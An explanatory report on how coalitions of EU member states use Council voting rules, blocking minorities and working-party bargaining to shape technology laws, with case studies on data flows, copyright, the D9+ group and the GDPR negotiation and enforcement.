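# Member state coalitions and their power over EU technology rules

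## How can a group of governments change or stop an EU law?

The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, in which ministers from the 27 national governments vote, jointly adopt most European Union (EU) laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposals. The EU made its main technology rules this way, including the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the 2024 AI Act. The European Council, the summit of heads of state and government, is a separate body that sets the EU's political direction but does not pass laws.

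A large enough group of governments can stop an EU law, but a single government rarely can. In much of the bargaining over a contested law, governments try to find out whether such a group exists, how united it is and what would make a member leave.

### The voting rule

Under Article 16(4) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), a qualified majority in the Council requires votes in favour from at least 55% of its members, and no fewer than fifteen, who together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. With 27 members, 55% comes to 14.85, so both minimums require fifteen states. About 80% of EU legislation passes under this rule, according to the Council's own guide, *Qualified majority*.

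Opponents can therefore block a law in two ways. Any thirteen states can block it, however small they are, because only fourteen remain on the other side. A smaller group can block it if its members represent more than 35% of the EU's population. The treaty calls such a group a blocking minority and requires it to include at least four governments. If fewer oppose the law, the qualified majority counts as reached, whatever share of the population the opponents represent. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that without this minimum, a very small number of the most populous states could hold up all the others.

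The floor sounds like a technicality until someone does the sum. In late 2023 Germany, France and Italy came out together against binding rules for foundation models, the large AI models that can do many different tasks. The population shares for that year, in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022), give:

18.59% (Germany) + 15.16% (France) + 13.32% (Italy) = 47.07%

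The rule that a law needs the support of states with 65% of the EU's population applies only if at least four states oppose it. If only Germany, France and Italy had voted against a law, it would have passed, even though the other 24 states held just 52.93% of the population, about 12 points below the threshold. If Malta, with 0.12% of the population, had joined them, the four opponents would have held 47.19% and blocked the law. Spain's vote would have had the same effect as Malta's.

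The fourth state can complete a blocking minority by abstaining instead of openly opposing the law, because an abstention counts as a vote against.

The Council recalculates the shares every January. For 2026 the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) contains these figures:

| Member state | Population (millions) | Share of EU population, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
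| Germany | 83.5 | 18.47% |
| France | 68.6 | 15.18% |
| Italy | 59.6 | 13.19% |
| Spain | 49.1 | 10.86% |
| Poland | 37.5 | 8.29% |
| Romania | 19.0 | 4.21% |
| Netherlands | 18.2 | 4.02% |
| The other 20 states together | 116.6 | 25.78% |

The five largest states hold 65.99% of the population, which leaves 34.01% for the remaining 22. That is just under the blocking threshold, so no group can block on population without at least one of the big five. Germany and France together have 33.65% and need only two more states with about 1.4% between them, such as Bulgaria and Malta. Italy, Spain, Poland and Belgium have 34.97% and would fall short by roughly 150,000 people. With the Netherlands instead of Belgium, the group would have 36.36% and could block.

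### From the proposal to the Council's mandate

Governments cannot normally propose an EU law, but they can ask the Commission to propose one and try to shape the draft before it appears. They can do this by circulating a non-paper, an informal, unsigned position paper from one or more governments. Because it is unsigned, a government can use it to float an idea and later drop it without much embarrassment. A joint letter is a firmer commitment because ministers sign it and often publish it. Either document also shows others in Brussels how many states support the demand and how much of the population they represent.

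After the Commission proposes a law, the Council sends the proposal to a working party of national officials, who go through it line by line. Researchers at the London School of Economics put the number of these specialised groups at around 150. The chair is usually a delegate of the Council presidency, the government whose turn it is to run the Council's business for six months. The presidency also writes the compromise texts and later negotiates with the Parliament on the Council's behalf.

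A coalition does its most detailed work in the Council of the EU's working parties, mostly in writing. The Council's working methods ask delegations to send in their positions before a meeting, to propose specific wording when they want a change, and to file jointly when their positions are identical. These requests are meant to save time, but they also help coalitions. When five delegations submit the same replacement paragraph, the chair gets a ready text and can see how many delegations support it. A speaker presenting to the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association of lobbying professionals, said that the working parties "often shape policy outcomes" and described the next level up as the Council's "engine room".

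That next level is Coreper, the committee of the governments' ambassadors to the EU. It meets in two formations, and the one made up of deputy ambassadors handles most legislation. Before ministers meet, Coreper tries to settle the points that the experts could not. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), files the ambassadors have agreed on can go to ministers as "A items" for approval without discussion, and the rest go as "B items" for debate.

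The same rules give an unhappy government several ways to delay a draft law. It can ask for the withdrawal of an A item, which then comes off the agenda unless the Council decides otherwise. It can oppose discussion of amendments that are not available in the official languages it specifies. If Coreper has not finished with a draft about a week before the ministers' meeting, the presidency normally has to remove it from the agenda. These procedures don't stop a law, but they can delay it by weeks, giving a coalition time to look for its fourth member.

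The government holding the Council presidency decides when to call a vote, and another government can force one only if a majority of the members agree. A group that wants to stop or change a text therefore concentrates on persuading the presidency that the text does not yet have a majority and that a particular concession would secure one. The presidency is usually willing to listen, because it has six months to produce agreements and the next presidency may have other priorities. This gives bargaining power to a coalition that can plausibly hold out until the handover.

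This work leads up to the negotiating mandate, the position the Council agrees before it starts to bargain with the Parliament. A mandate adopted by ministers is called a general approach. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains that the mandate does not replace the Council's formal position in law. It does, however, set the line that the presidency has to defend. A coalition's effort is therefore most effective before the mandate is agreed, because the presidency must argue for whatever the coalition gets into it. To add anything later, the coalition has to persuade both the Parliament and the other governments in the Council.

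Outsiders see least when the Council is forming its negotiating position. *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, by Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, notes that the Council does not publish votes on that position, and their database covers only the votes that the Council makes public. In an inquiry that began in 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, found that the Council did not systematically record which governments took which positions in its preparatory bodies. In 2023 the EU's courts ruled that the Council had to grant access to working-party documents on a legislative file. Much of what outsiders know about coalitions still comes from non-papers, letters, leaks and comparisons of successive drafts.

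### Trilogue and the final votes

Once Parliament and the Council each have a negotiating mandate, they negotiate the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), written for the Parliament's research service, describes how the practice developed in the 1990s and became the standard route. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, the institutions held 973 trilogue meetings and concluded 415 legislative files, 118 of them without any trilogue. That works out to a little over three meetings for each of the other 297 files.

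The negotiators work from a table with four columns. Three hold the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and the fourth records compromise wording as they agree on it. The presidency leads the negotiations for the Council. The other 26 governments have to work through it, mainly when it reports back to Coreper and asks how far it may compromise.

Governments with a blocking minority have power over the Council presidency because any deal reached in trilogue is provisional, and the Council must still approve it by qualified majority. They can tell the presidency in advance that they will reject a deal containing a given clause. The presidency can present this to the Parliament's negotiators as a hard limit, which can strengthen its bargaining position, since members of the Parliament know that a text the Council cannot adopt will not become law.

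A coalition's threat to block a law is more credible if its members would accept having no law at all. If they want the law and dislike only one chapter, the other governments know that blocking it would also lose them the parts they want. The presidency may then hold the vote anyway, or win over the least committed member with a small concession. The Parliament can also refuse a deal, so a coalition that pushes the Council's position too far may end up with a stalemate it did not want.

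The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) provides for up to three readings of a law and sets no time limit for the first. The deadline at second reading favours the Council, because its text becomes law unless the Parliament rejects or amends it within three months, or four with an extension, by a majority of all its members. If the two sides still disagree, a conciliation committee has six weeks, or eight with an extension, to agree on a joint text, and the law fails if it cannot. In 2019–2024, the institutions adopted 86% of proposals at first reading and the other 14% early in the second, so almost all coalition bargaining takes place without a legal deadline. A blocking minority at first reading can therefore get its way for a year or two by holding together, without having to defeat the law.

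A law's text rarely changes once negotiators have reached a deal. Members of the Parliament can still propose amendments in plenary, but any that passed would force a new negotiation with the Council, and the EU's General Court has observed that most trilogue deals go through without substantial amendment. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* warns that Council mandates have become more prone to last-minute splits because governments that are weak at home have less room to compromise in Brussels. That may well be right, but EUmatrix sells monitoring of government positions, and its published figures cover final votes, not whether mandates held.

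### Why governments seldom lose a vote

Governments rarely lose votes in the Council. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (2024), from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, covers more than 1,300 public Council votes from the end of 2009 to September 2023. In almost 83% of them no government voted against, though a majority could have overruled dissenters. In 64% every government voted in favour, without abstentions. Four or more states rarely lost the same vote, and France lost only five times in the whole period. In March 2024 Germany and France lost a public vote together for the first time, on a directive about the rights of people who work through online platforms. They could not block it alone because a blocking minority needs at least four states.

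In EUmatrix's count of over 1,700 decisions up to March 2025, the share of unanimous decisions fell from more than 70% in 2020–2022 to below 60%. An update in its *EU Council* (2026) shows the same trend, with Hungary as the main outlier. More than half of the decisions still pass without open dissent.

Decisions made without a formal vote can hide disagreement between governments. The political scientist Stéphanie Novak interviewed Council members between 2006 and 2008. In *The Opacity of Consensus* (2011), she reports that Coreper takes most decisions without a formal vote, but that everyone in the room is counting the likely votes. The presidency talks to governments one by one to work out whether it has a majority and, if it does, announces it. If nobody objects, the decision is made.

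Her account also explains why governments stay vague. A delegation that announces its support early gets no further concessions, since the presidency already has its vote, and one that announces flat opposition gets none because the presidency will look for a partner that asks for less. Delegations gain the most by seeming open to persuasion, so they take a hard line in the meeting and hint at flexibility in private. Blocking minorities form amid this uncertainty, and the presidency tries to break them up by offering concessions to one member at a time.

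A government that sees it has lost usually drops its opposition. *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Novak, 2014) attributes this mainly to fear of blame, because journalists and voters at home take a public no vote as a sign that the minister negotiated badly. Ambassadors also have to work together on the next file, and they believe that being seen with the majority helps them in the long run. Some governments instead vote no to send a signal to an audience at home, knowing that the law will pass anyway. Novak names Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, then still a member, as the most inclined to do this.

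She also describes two unwritten rules. First, the presidency tries to accommodate a government that says a measure threatens its vital interests, even when there is already a majority for it. This habit goes back to the Luxembourg compromise of 1966, which ended a French boycott of the Council. Second, the presidency does not let a large state be outvoted. The voting data support the second rule for France but less clearly for Germany, which SWP found had been on the losing side almost as often as Poland or Hungary since 2010. Germany may often vote no for the benefit of its domestic audience, but the voting record does not show motives.

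Häge (2013), in *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*, explains consensus as a by-product of blocking. Governments form blocking coalitions, neither side can pass a text without the other, and the final compromise satisfies nearly everybody. In Novak's gloomier account, the presidency stops making concessions as soon as it has a majority, and the losing governments keep quiet about their defeat. The two accounts probably describe different legislative files. In Häge's model, any group that reaches the blocking threshold wins concessions, while in Novak's, a group that falls one state short may get nothing. The public record would look the same in both cases.

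Both explanations depend on the possibility of a vote. A government negotiates differently when it knows that the others can proceed without it, and so does a presidency when it knows that four states could block a proposal. The published figures are a poor guide to how often this happens because they cover only laws that the Council adopted, and so omit proposals that a blocking minority kept off the agenda.

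Novak's interviews predate the current voting rule, which took effect in November 2014. She expected the new rule to change little, and the SWP figures are consistent with that.

### Where a majority is not enough

Governments can block a proposal more easily than they can rewrite it. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity. If twenty governments want to delete a chapter and the Commission refuses, a single government that sides with the Commission can save the chapter.

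The Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal without the Commission's agreement. This rule is seldom so restrictive in practice, because the Commission may alter its own proposal at any time until the Council has acted. If the Commission accepts the governments' change, a qualified majority is enough. Its consent therefore helps a coalition greatly, and governments lobby for it throughout the negotiations. At second reading, the Council also needs unanimity to accept any Parliament amendment on which the Commission has given a negative opinion. The unanimity requirement is lifted only in conciliation, a stage that the institutions no longer reach.

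Observers disagree about how the Commission uses this position. Del Monte cites one expert who argues that it acts more as a party to the talks than as a broker, defending its draft and in exceptional cases withdrawing it. Others find that Parliament and Council increasingly press it to change its proposals to suit them. In either case, a coalition has reason to seek the Commission's support.

A few subjects need unanimity from the start. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists, among others, foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. A common EU tax on digital services would therefore need unanimity, whereas the GDPR and the AI Act needed only a qualified majority. An abstention helps to block a law under qualified majority but does not prevent a unanimous decision, so a government that wants to stop a tax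 law has to vote against it.

The threshold changes again after a law is in force. Many technology laws let the Commission fix details later in delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. To object in the Council, governments need a majority instead of a blocking minority.

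## Which governments side together on technology?

On most technology laws, a group of small and mid-sized states that includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Estonia wants open markets and light rules for online companies. France usually wants more public control over data and more duties for large platforms. Germany, Spain and Poland switch sides from law to law. Each of the three is large enough that its support can give the losing side enough votes to block a law.

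The most detailed evidence covers 2016 to 2019. *A step back to look ahead* (Perarnaud, 2021) compares what governments wanted in three negotiations: a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, a new telecoms code and a directive on copyright. All three were part of the Digital Single Market, the Commission's programme for removing national barriers to online business.

### Measuring what governments want

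Perarnaud took governments' opening positions from a data set that he and Javier Arregui, a fellow political scientist, built from 145 interviews with national negotiators and EU officials in Brussels. It covers 16 laws from 2016 to 2019 that governments disputed and that needed only a qualified majority. The data set is the third round of a long-running project called Decision-making in the European Union.

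The interviewees first named the main points on which governments disagreed once the Commission had made its proposal. For each point, they placed every government and EU institution on a line from one extreme demand to the other. They also estimated how much each one cared about the point, which political scientists call salience. They had to justify every estimate with evidence, and the researchers compared the answers with documents.

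The second score distinguishes between governments that a list of names would group together. Cyprus backed France on copyright, but France had a large content industry to protect, while Cyprus had little at stake and would have been easier to win over.

Perarnaud acknowledges that the method covers only the negotiation, not the lobbying before a proposal appears or what governments do with the law afterwards. It also has the usual weaknesses of expert surveys. The researchers picked only disputed laws that passed, so they left out undisputed laws, on which governments may have agreed, and proposals that failed, which a coalition may have blocked.

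### Three negotiations, four disputes

This is how the governments lined up, according to Perarnaud:

| Point in dispute | For open markets or lighter rules | For more control or more duties |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the free flow of data | Estonia, Denmark, Ireland, Czechia, Poland, UK, Netherlands, Sweden | France, Germany; less strongly Spain, Hungary, Austria, Greece |
| Telecoms rules for messaging services | Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Czechia, Netherlands, Luxembourg, Ireland, UK, Belgium | France, Spain; less strongly Germany, Poland |
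| Upload filters for copyrighted works | Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, Czechia, Estonia, Luxembourg, Sweden, UK | France, Spain; less strongly Portugal, Cyprus, Greece; Germany, with an exemption for small firms |
| Payment to press publishers | Finland, Netherlands, Poland | France, Germany; less strongly Portugal, Italy, Spain |

The fight over data began well before the Commission's proposal. Some governments required certain data to stay on servers inside their borders. In December 2016 sixteen heads of state and government, among them the leaders of all eight governments in the table's first row, asked the president of the European Council for measures to end this practice. France and Germany opposed such measures. Under pressure from French officials, the Commission delayed its draft for about a year. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the Commission's drafts, gave two negative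 opinions, partly because the text also covered personal data and so overlapped with the GDPR. The Commission published its proposal in September 2017.

Governments then argued about exceptions. France and Germany wanted them for public data storage and national security. Perarnaud attributes this to the weakness of their cloud industries in world markets and to worries about cybersecurity and intellectual property. Estonia had the opposite interest. Its state and economy run largely on digital services, and it wanted to be able to keep data abroad in case its own systems were attacked.

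The governments that wanted few exceptions met regularly, worked on compromise texts together and broke up a blocking minority. Perarnaud does not list the minority's members, but if they were the six governments that wanted wide exceptions, they represented about 44% of the EU's population at the time. Without Spain they would have had about 35%, the threshold for blocking. Spain gradually changed its position, and Perarnaud considers that shift essential to the result. Under the 2018 regulation, a government can require local storage only for reasons of public security.

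In *Dr. Trisha Meyer in conversation with Clément Perarnaud*, Perarnaud says France and Germany "appeared outmanoeuvred". That is fair, but the smaller states had other advantages besides good coordination. The Commission wanted the law, so opponents would have needed unanimity to rewrite it against the Commission's will. Estonia held the Council presidency when the proposal came out, and Germany agreed on its own position only in the last stages of the Council's work. One case can't show which of these factors mattered most.

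In September 2016, the Commission proposed a telecoms code that would extend telecoms rules to internet-based communication services. Services that connect people through ordinary phone numbers would have to respect the code's consumer rights, while services without phone numbers, such as Facebook Messenger and Gmail, would face only a few provisions. Spain wanted to put all of them under the authorisation regime that applies to phone companies. Nine governments replied that regulating services without phone numbers was unjustified and could hamper innovation. The directive adopted in 2018 kept the Commission's structure and doesn't require messaging services to get an authorisation.

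The copyright directive divided governments more deeply, mainly over how far platforms had to go to stop users from uploading protected works. France and Spain wanted platforms of every size to be liable and to check uploads in advance. Eight governments accepted a complaints procedure for users but opposed any rule that would force platforms to install automatic filters. Germany wanted filters for the sake of its rights holders, but its economy ministry insisted on exempting companies with an annual turnover below €20 million.

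Disagreement over that exemption nearly stopped the law from passing. In January 2019 the presidency failed to get a majority for a revised mandate, and Germany was among the governments that refused. In early February France and Germany reached a compromise under which a platform would get lighter duties only if it was less than three years old, had a turnover below €10 million and had fewer than 5 million visitors a month. The Council agreed on its mandate within days. In the final vote that April, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Luxembourg voted against, and Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia abstained. Without Germany, these nine governments were too few and represented too little of the EU's population to block the law.

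The same directive gave press publishers a right to payment when services such as Google News use their articles. France and Germany cared most about this right because they have large publishers and news agencies, and Germany already had a similar national law. Finland, the Netherlands and Poland feared it would hurt their news start-ups.

### The digital like-minded group and the D9+

The open camp has two informal groups with overlapping membership. Negotiators in Brussels run the digital like-minded group, and ministers in the capitals run the D9+. Two of Perarnaud's interviewees described the overlap as a problem.

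Danish and Estonian diplomats started the like-minded group when the Commission published its Digital Single Market strategy in 2015. The group consists mostly of attachés, the officials who sit in the working parties, though ambassadors can also meet in this format. By 2019 it included 17 member states. They share a liberal view of the internal market, though some, such as Bulgaria, are not digitally advanced. The group has no public presence and works only when its members agree. They agreed on free data flows, so they sent letters from heads of government before the proposal and coordinated on texts after it. They were too divided on copyright to use the group.

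The D9 grew out of a 2016 Boston Consulting Group report that Google paid for. The consultants named nine "digital frontrunners" and urged them to coordinate their policies. The technology news site Silicon Republic lists the nine as Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. In September 2016 Ann Linde, Sweden's minister for EU affairs and trade, launched the D9 with the same countries, except that the United Kingdom replaced Norway, which is not in the EU. One of Perarnaud's interviewees confirmed that the report was part of the inspiration, and Perarnaud treats the report as an example of indirect lobbying.

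It is less clear how much Google gained for its money. CEPA, a Washington think tank that interviewed a dozen officials, business representatives and experts in early 2024, found that the founders never meant the group to fight EU regulation. Its members pushed to make online marketplaces liable for dangerous products and later supported the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws aimed largely at companies like Google. More broadly, Bérut (2025), in *EU Policy-Making in the Digital Age*, reviewed 126 publications on EU digital policy and found that large technology companies do not always get their way, despite spending heavily on lobbying. The report probably helped to organise governments that already agreed with Google on cross-border data and trade.

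The D9 became the D9+ because nine mostly small states had too few votes to decide anything, as some negotiators pointed out, and because Poland and Czechia were unhappy at being left out. Those two joined first, followed by Spain and Portugal in 2019. Slovenia joined last. Ireland's Department of Enterprise gives the year as 2023 in *Ireland's AI and Digital Minister Niamh Smyth leads Irish delegation* (2025), but Slovenia's minister still signed a declaration as an observer in April 2024.

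The eight D9+ founders still in the EU have about 13% of its population and could not block a law alone. Enlargement has brought the group to thirteen members, exactly enough to block a law by number of states, but only if none of them supports it. If Spain left the group, the remaining twelve would have about 27% of the population and would need other states to join them to block a law.

Coalitions on technology seldom hold together well. CEPA concluded that the D9+ group of governments "punches below its weight". CEPA's interviewees described two members, Denmark and Spain, as keen to crack down on large American companies, and two others, Finland and Ireland, as strongly pro-business. The group's ministers meet only twice a year, and governments volunteer to chair it for six months at a time. When CEPA conducted its interviews, the group had no mission statement or website.

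CEPA does credit the D9+ with two successes. The group circulated a non-paper against a French-led cloud security certificate that would have restricted American providers, and most of its members opposed a plan to make large internet companies pay for telecoms networks. CEPA favours open markets and urges the group to campaign against French-led protectionism, so it has some reason to see these as the group's victories. Erixon, Lamprecht and colleagues make a similar appeal in *Leadership in European Digital Policy*. Their institute discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft help fund its digital work.

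Companies also lobby the ministers through the B9+, a group of employers' federations from the member countries that usually meets with the ministers and sends them its demands beforehand. CEPA found that the ministers did not always listen. Before a 2023 meeting in Poland, the federations asked for changes to the Data Act and closer cooperation with the United States, but the ministers took up neither request.

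### Does the pattern still hold?

Since 2024 the D9+ has campaigned mainly for fewer and simpler rules. In April 2024 its ministers asked for "a high threshold for further digital regulation" in the next legislative term and a review of existing laws (D9+, *Ministerial Declaration*, 2024). In Amsterdam in March 2025 they went further, calling for a rulebook "deregulated where possible", and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, replied that she had no plans to weaken the AI Act or the platform laws (Lemaire, *Digital laws will not be watered down*, 2025).

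The D9+'s *Lisbon Declaration* (2025) followed in October and demanded that the "expected digital Omnibus" be ambitious. The Commission proposed that package, including changes to the AI Act, a month later. The declaration can't have been the package's origin, because the ministers already expected it, but it showed the Commission that thirteen governments would welcome a bold version.

By June 2026 the D9+ ministers were more careful. Their *Luxembourg Declaration* (2026) supported the omnibus process as long as it kept the laws' "underlying objectives intact". It also called for platforms that are safe for minors by design and for EU-wide age checks that protect privacy. Estonia added a footnote rejecting general age limits on social media. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, also signed. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the D9+ Ministerial Meeting* (2026), the presidency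 and the Commission take part in these meetings, and this one was held the day before the Council's telecoms ministers met. The group therefore has direct access to the people who draft proposals and compromise texts.

Governments are still divided along the old lines over openness to the rest of the world. Most now want "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, but *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) finds them still split between strict autonomy and partnerships with trusted countries. The open camp has had some success with the wording. In March 2025 the D9+ (2025) called for sovereignty "in an open manner", and the final declaration of a Franco-German summit in November 2025 contained the same phrase. The D9+ has also moved towards the other side. In June 2026 its ministers discussed giving priority in public procurement to European suppliers where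 they are competitive.

The two camps have moved closer together on how much to regulate. France, once the leading advocate of strict platform rules, asked for lighter rules on AI in late 2023, and Germany and Italy joined it. Some D9+ members, meanwhile, have doubts about loosening rules. At the Lisbon meeting, Luxembourg's minister, Elisabeth Margue, argued that "rigorous enforcement" of the existing laws must be the top priority, the local news site Chronicle.lu reported. The assumption that small northern states always want less regulation and France always wants more now fails for many laws. Declarations are weaker evidence than Perarnaud's scores, because a minister can sign general wording without giving anything up.

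### Who gets their way?

Political scientists usually measure a government's success in the Council by how close the final result is to its opening position, with both placed on a scale from 0 to 100. *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, by Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues, gives an example from the euro crisis. Governments disagreed about whether the International Monetary Fund should take part in rescue programmes. Finland wanted this as a rule (100), Spain preferred to decide case by case (50) and France opposed it (0). The outcome was 100, so Finland scored 100, Spain 50 and France 0.

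Lundgren and colleagues applied this measure to 39 disputed issues in the eurozone reforms of 2010 to 2015. They found no clear winners and little sign that large states did better, although most commentators at the time thought that Germany was dictating terms. Governments did better when their opening position was close to the average of all governments, or when it matched the Commission's. Both helped more when a qualified majority was enough, as it is for technology laws. Economic weight, votes and good contacts mattered less.

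The study offers several reasons why large states did no better. Germany and others were so committed to saving the euro that the rest could exploit them. Large states often took extreme positions and so had further to move to reach a compromise. They may also have used their influence earlier, when governments decided which issues to negotiate, and the measure leaves out that stage.

A government also scores well if its wishes happen to lie near the eventual compromise, even if it did nothing. Governments that agree with the Commission may likewise do better because the Commission proposes what it expects governments to accept, a possibility that Lundgren and colleagues also consider. High scores for small states therefore don't prove that they have power, but they are evidence against the idea that large states simply get what they want.

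Perarnaud puts more weight on skill. In his 2021 article he links success to the size and organisation of a government's office in Brussels, its contacts in the Parliament and how early it knows what it wants. In *Power to the connected?* (2022), he examines the telecoms code and a law against geoblocking, the practice of refusing online customers from other countries, and similarly concludes that governments with more resources in Brussels and faster coordination at home are better at forming coalitions. The eurozone study, by contrast, found that contacts mattered little. Contacts among negotiators may have mattered more for the technology laws because attachés did much of the work on them, whereas heads of government and finance ministers settled much of the euro crisis.

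Germany is the clearest example of a large state that is slow to take a position, because several ministries, and sometimes the Länder (its federal states), have to agree before its diplomats can take one. The justice and economy ministries often disagree on digital laws. Germany took two years after the Commission's proposal to settle its position on copyright filters. During that time France had no firm German position to coordinate with, and Perarnaud found that the two countries' negotiators rarely worked together.

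Governments that take a position late have one advantage, because Novak's interviews showed that the presidency makes its offers to governments that still seem open to persuasion, and a country as large as Germany is worth waiting for. But a government without a position cannot submit wording, and by the time it has one, the others have usually written most of the text. On copyright, Germany got its exemption in the last weeks, but with half the turnover limit it had asked for and two extra conditions.

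## What did governments change in the GDPR, and what are they changing now?

The General Data Protection Regulation took more than four years to negotiate, and the Council used most of that time. The Commission proposed the law in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive, which national parliaments had turned into 27 different sets of rules. The Parliament agreed its position in March 2014, but the governments did not agree theirs until June 2015. The trilogue then took six months. The Parliament and the Council adopted the text in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018.

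The GDPR governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. They need a legal basis for each use, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's own interests do not override. When the negotiators reached their deal, the Council of the EU (2015) presented it as giving people more control over their data, including easier access and a right to have it erased.

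### What the governments wanted

Germany wanted to keep control of data protection in its public sector. An EU regulation applies directly and displaces national law, and the German federation and its sixteen Länder already had detailed laws on this for their own authorities. The interior ministry argued that a single EU text would be vaguer than those laws and in places weaker, while critics suspected the ministry of stalling. Sweden wanted to protect public access to official documents, and Austria wanted to be free to keep stricter rules. In 2013 eight governments, including those of the UK, Sweden, Denmark and Belgium, still preferred a directive, which each country could have adapted.

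The UK mainly wanted lighter duties for companies. Its justice ministry estimated in 2012 that the proposal would cost the British economy between £100 million and £360 million a year, while the Commission expected it to save European businesses €2.3 billion. Ireland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2013, rewrote the chapter on companies' duties so that they would grow with the risk, and a bakery with a customer list would have to do less than a hospital.

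Governments also disagreed about who should supervise a company that is active in several countries. The Commission proposed a single lead regulator, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base. Companies liked the idea, and so did Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European headquarters. France and Germany feared that their citizens would depend on a foreign authority. In December 2013 the head of the Council's legal service told ministers that the plan could violate people's right to an effective remedy, since someone in Vienna might have to go to court in Dublin. Ministers did not settle the point until March 2015.

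### What Snowden changed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to disclose the agency's surveillance programmes. Justice ministers discussed the Irish draft the same week but did not agree on it. Governments could previously present their objections as a defence of small firms or national traditions, but now they risked appearing to leave their citizens' data to American companies and the NSA. Chancellor Angela Merkel, whose interior ministry had been one of the main sceptics, called in July for strict European rules. In October the Parliament's lead committee approved its text by a large majority.

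The Council still moved slowly after the disclosures. The Commission wanted the law adopted before the European elections of May 2014. At a summit in October 2013, heads of government agreed on a loose reference to 2015 after the British prime minister, David Cameron, had pressed for more time. The Council agreed its mandate twenty months later. Governments now found it hard to oppose a strong law openly, but they could still rewrite it article by article in the working party, where few outsiders were watching. The GDPR doesn't restrict the intelligence services whose work had caused the outcry, because national security is outside EU law.

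### Proposal, Council position and law

| | Commission, January 2012 | Council, June 2015 | GDPR, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | One set of rules, with exceptions for areas such as journalism, health and employment | States may also keep or add specific rules for processing by the public sector | Public-sector clause kept; states also set the age of a child's consent between 13 and 16 |
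| Lead regulator | The authority at the company's main base is responsible; the others can comment | The lead authority must seek agreement with the others; a European board settles disputes | Council model |
| Reporting data breaches to the regulator | All breaches, within 24 hours where feasible | Only those likely to cause a high risk, within 72 hours | All within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely |
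| Data protection officer | Public bodies, companies with 250 or more employees and those whose core business is monitoring people | Voluntary, unless EU or national law requires one | Public bodies, and organisations whose core business is large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data |

The Council got most of what it wanted on the first two points. Germany kept its special rules for public authorities, and a further clause lets each state decide whether its regulator may fine public authorities, which Germany chose not to allow. Governments and Parliament also cut the Commission's powers, reducing the number of provisions under which it could adopt delegated acts from 26 in the proposal to two in the final text.

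The Council and the Parliament reached a roughly even compromise on companies' duties. Duties depend on risk throughout the law, but the Parliament kept data protection officers compulsory for riskier organisations and kept a low threshold for reporting breaches. Austria voted against the law in April 2016 because it thought parts of it were weaker than the old directive, but no other member state joined it and the law passed.

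### Enforcement from Dublin

The lead-regulator system made Ireland's Data Protection Commission responsible for much of the enforcement against large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities and can overrule the lead authority by a two-thirds majority.

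In December 2020, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, the board told Ireland to raise the fine, and the final amount in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 the board made Ireland fine Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although Ireland had not planned to impose a fine.

Critics say Ireland is too slow and too lenient with companies that matter to its economy. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Helen Dixon, then the head of the Irish authority, disputed the figure and said investigations of companies with large legal teams must follow every procedural step or fail in court. Ireland's fines had reached about €4 billion by mid-2025, far more than any other country's. That total supports Ireland's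 defence, but the WhatsApp and Meta fines depended on pressure from other countries' authorities. So the safeguard that France, Germany and others wrote into the Commission's plan has achieved some of what they wanted, though slowly.

Governments then tried to speed the system up. In June 2024 they agreed a position on a procedural regulation, which Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on additional procedural rules for application of GDPR* describes as a roadmap for handling cross-border cases. The Council approved the final text on 17 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises streamlining of GDPR rules for data transfers between countries* (2025). PwC's *Council adopts regulation to speed up cross-border data protection complaints* explains that authorities will use the same information to judge whether a complaint is admissible, wherever someone files it.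 Investigations should normally end within 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The regulation doesn't change which authority leads, so the big cases will stay in Dublin, and it applies only from April 2027.

### The data omnibus: few governments had asked for it

Three days after that vote, the Commission sent the Council a proposal to amend the GDPR itself, along with the rules on cookies and several data laws. This data omnibus was separate from the omnibus that changed the AI Act.

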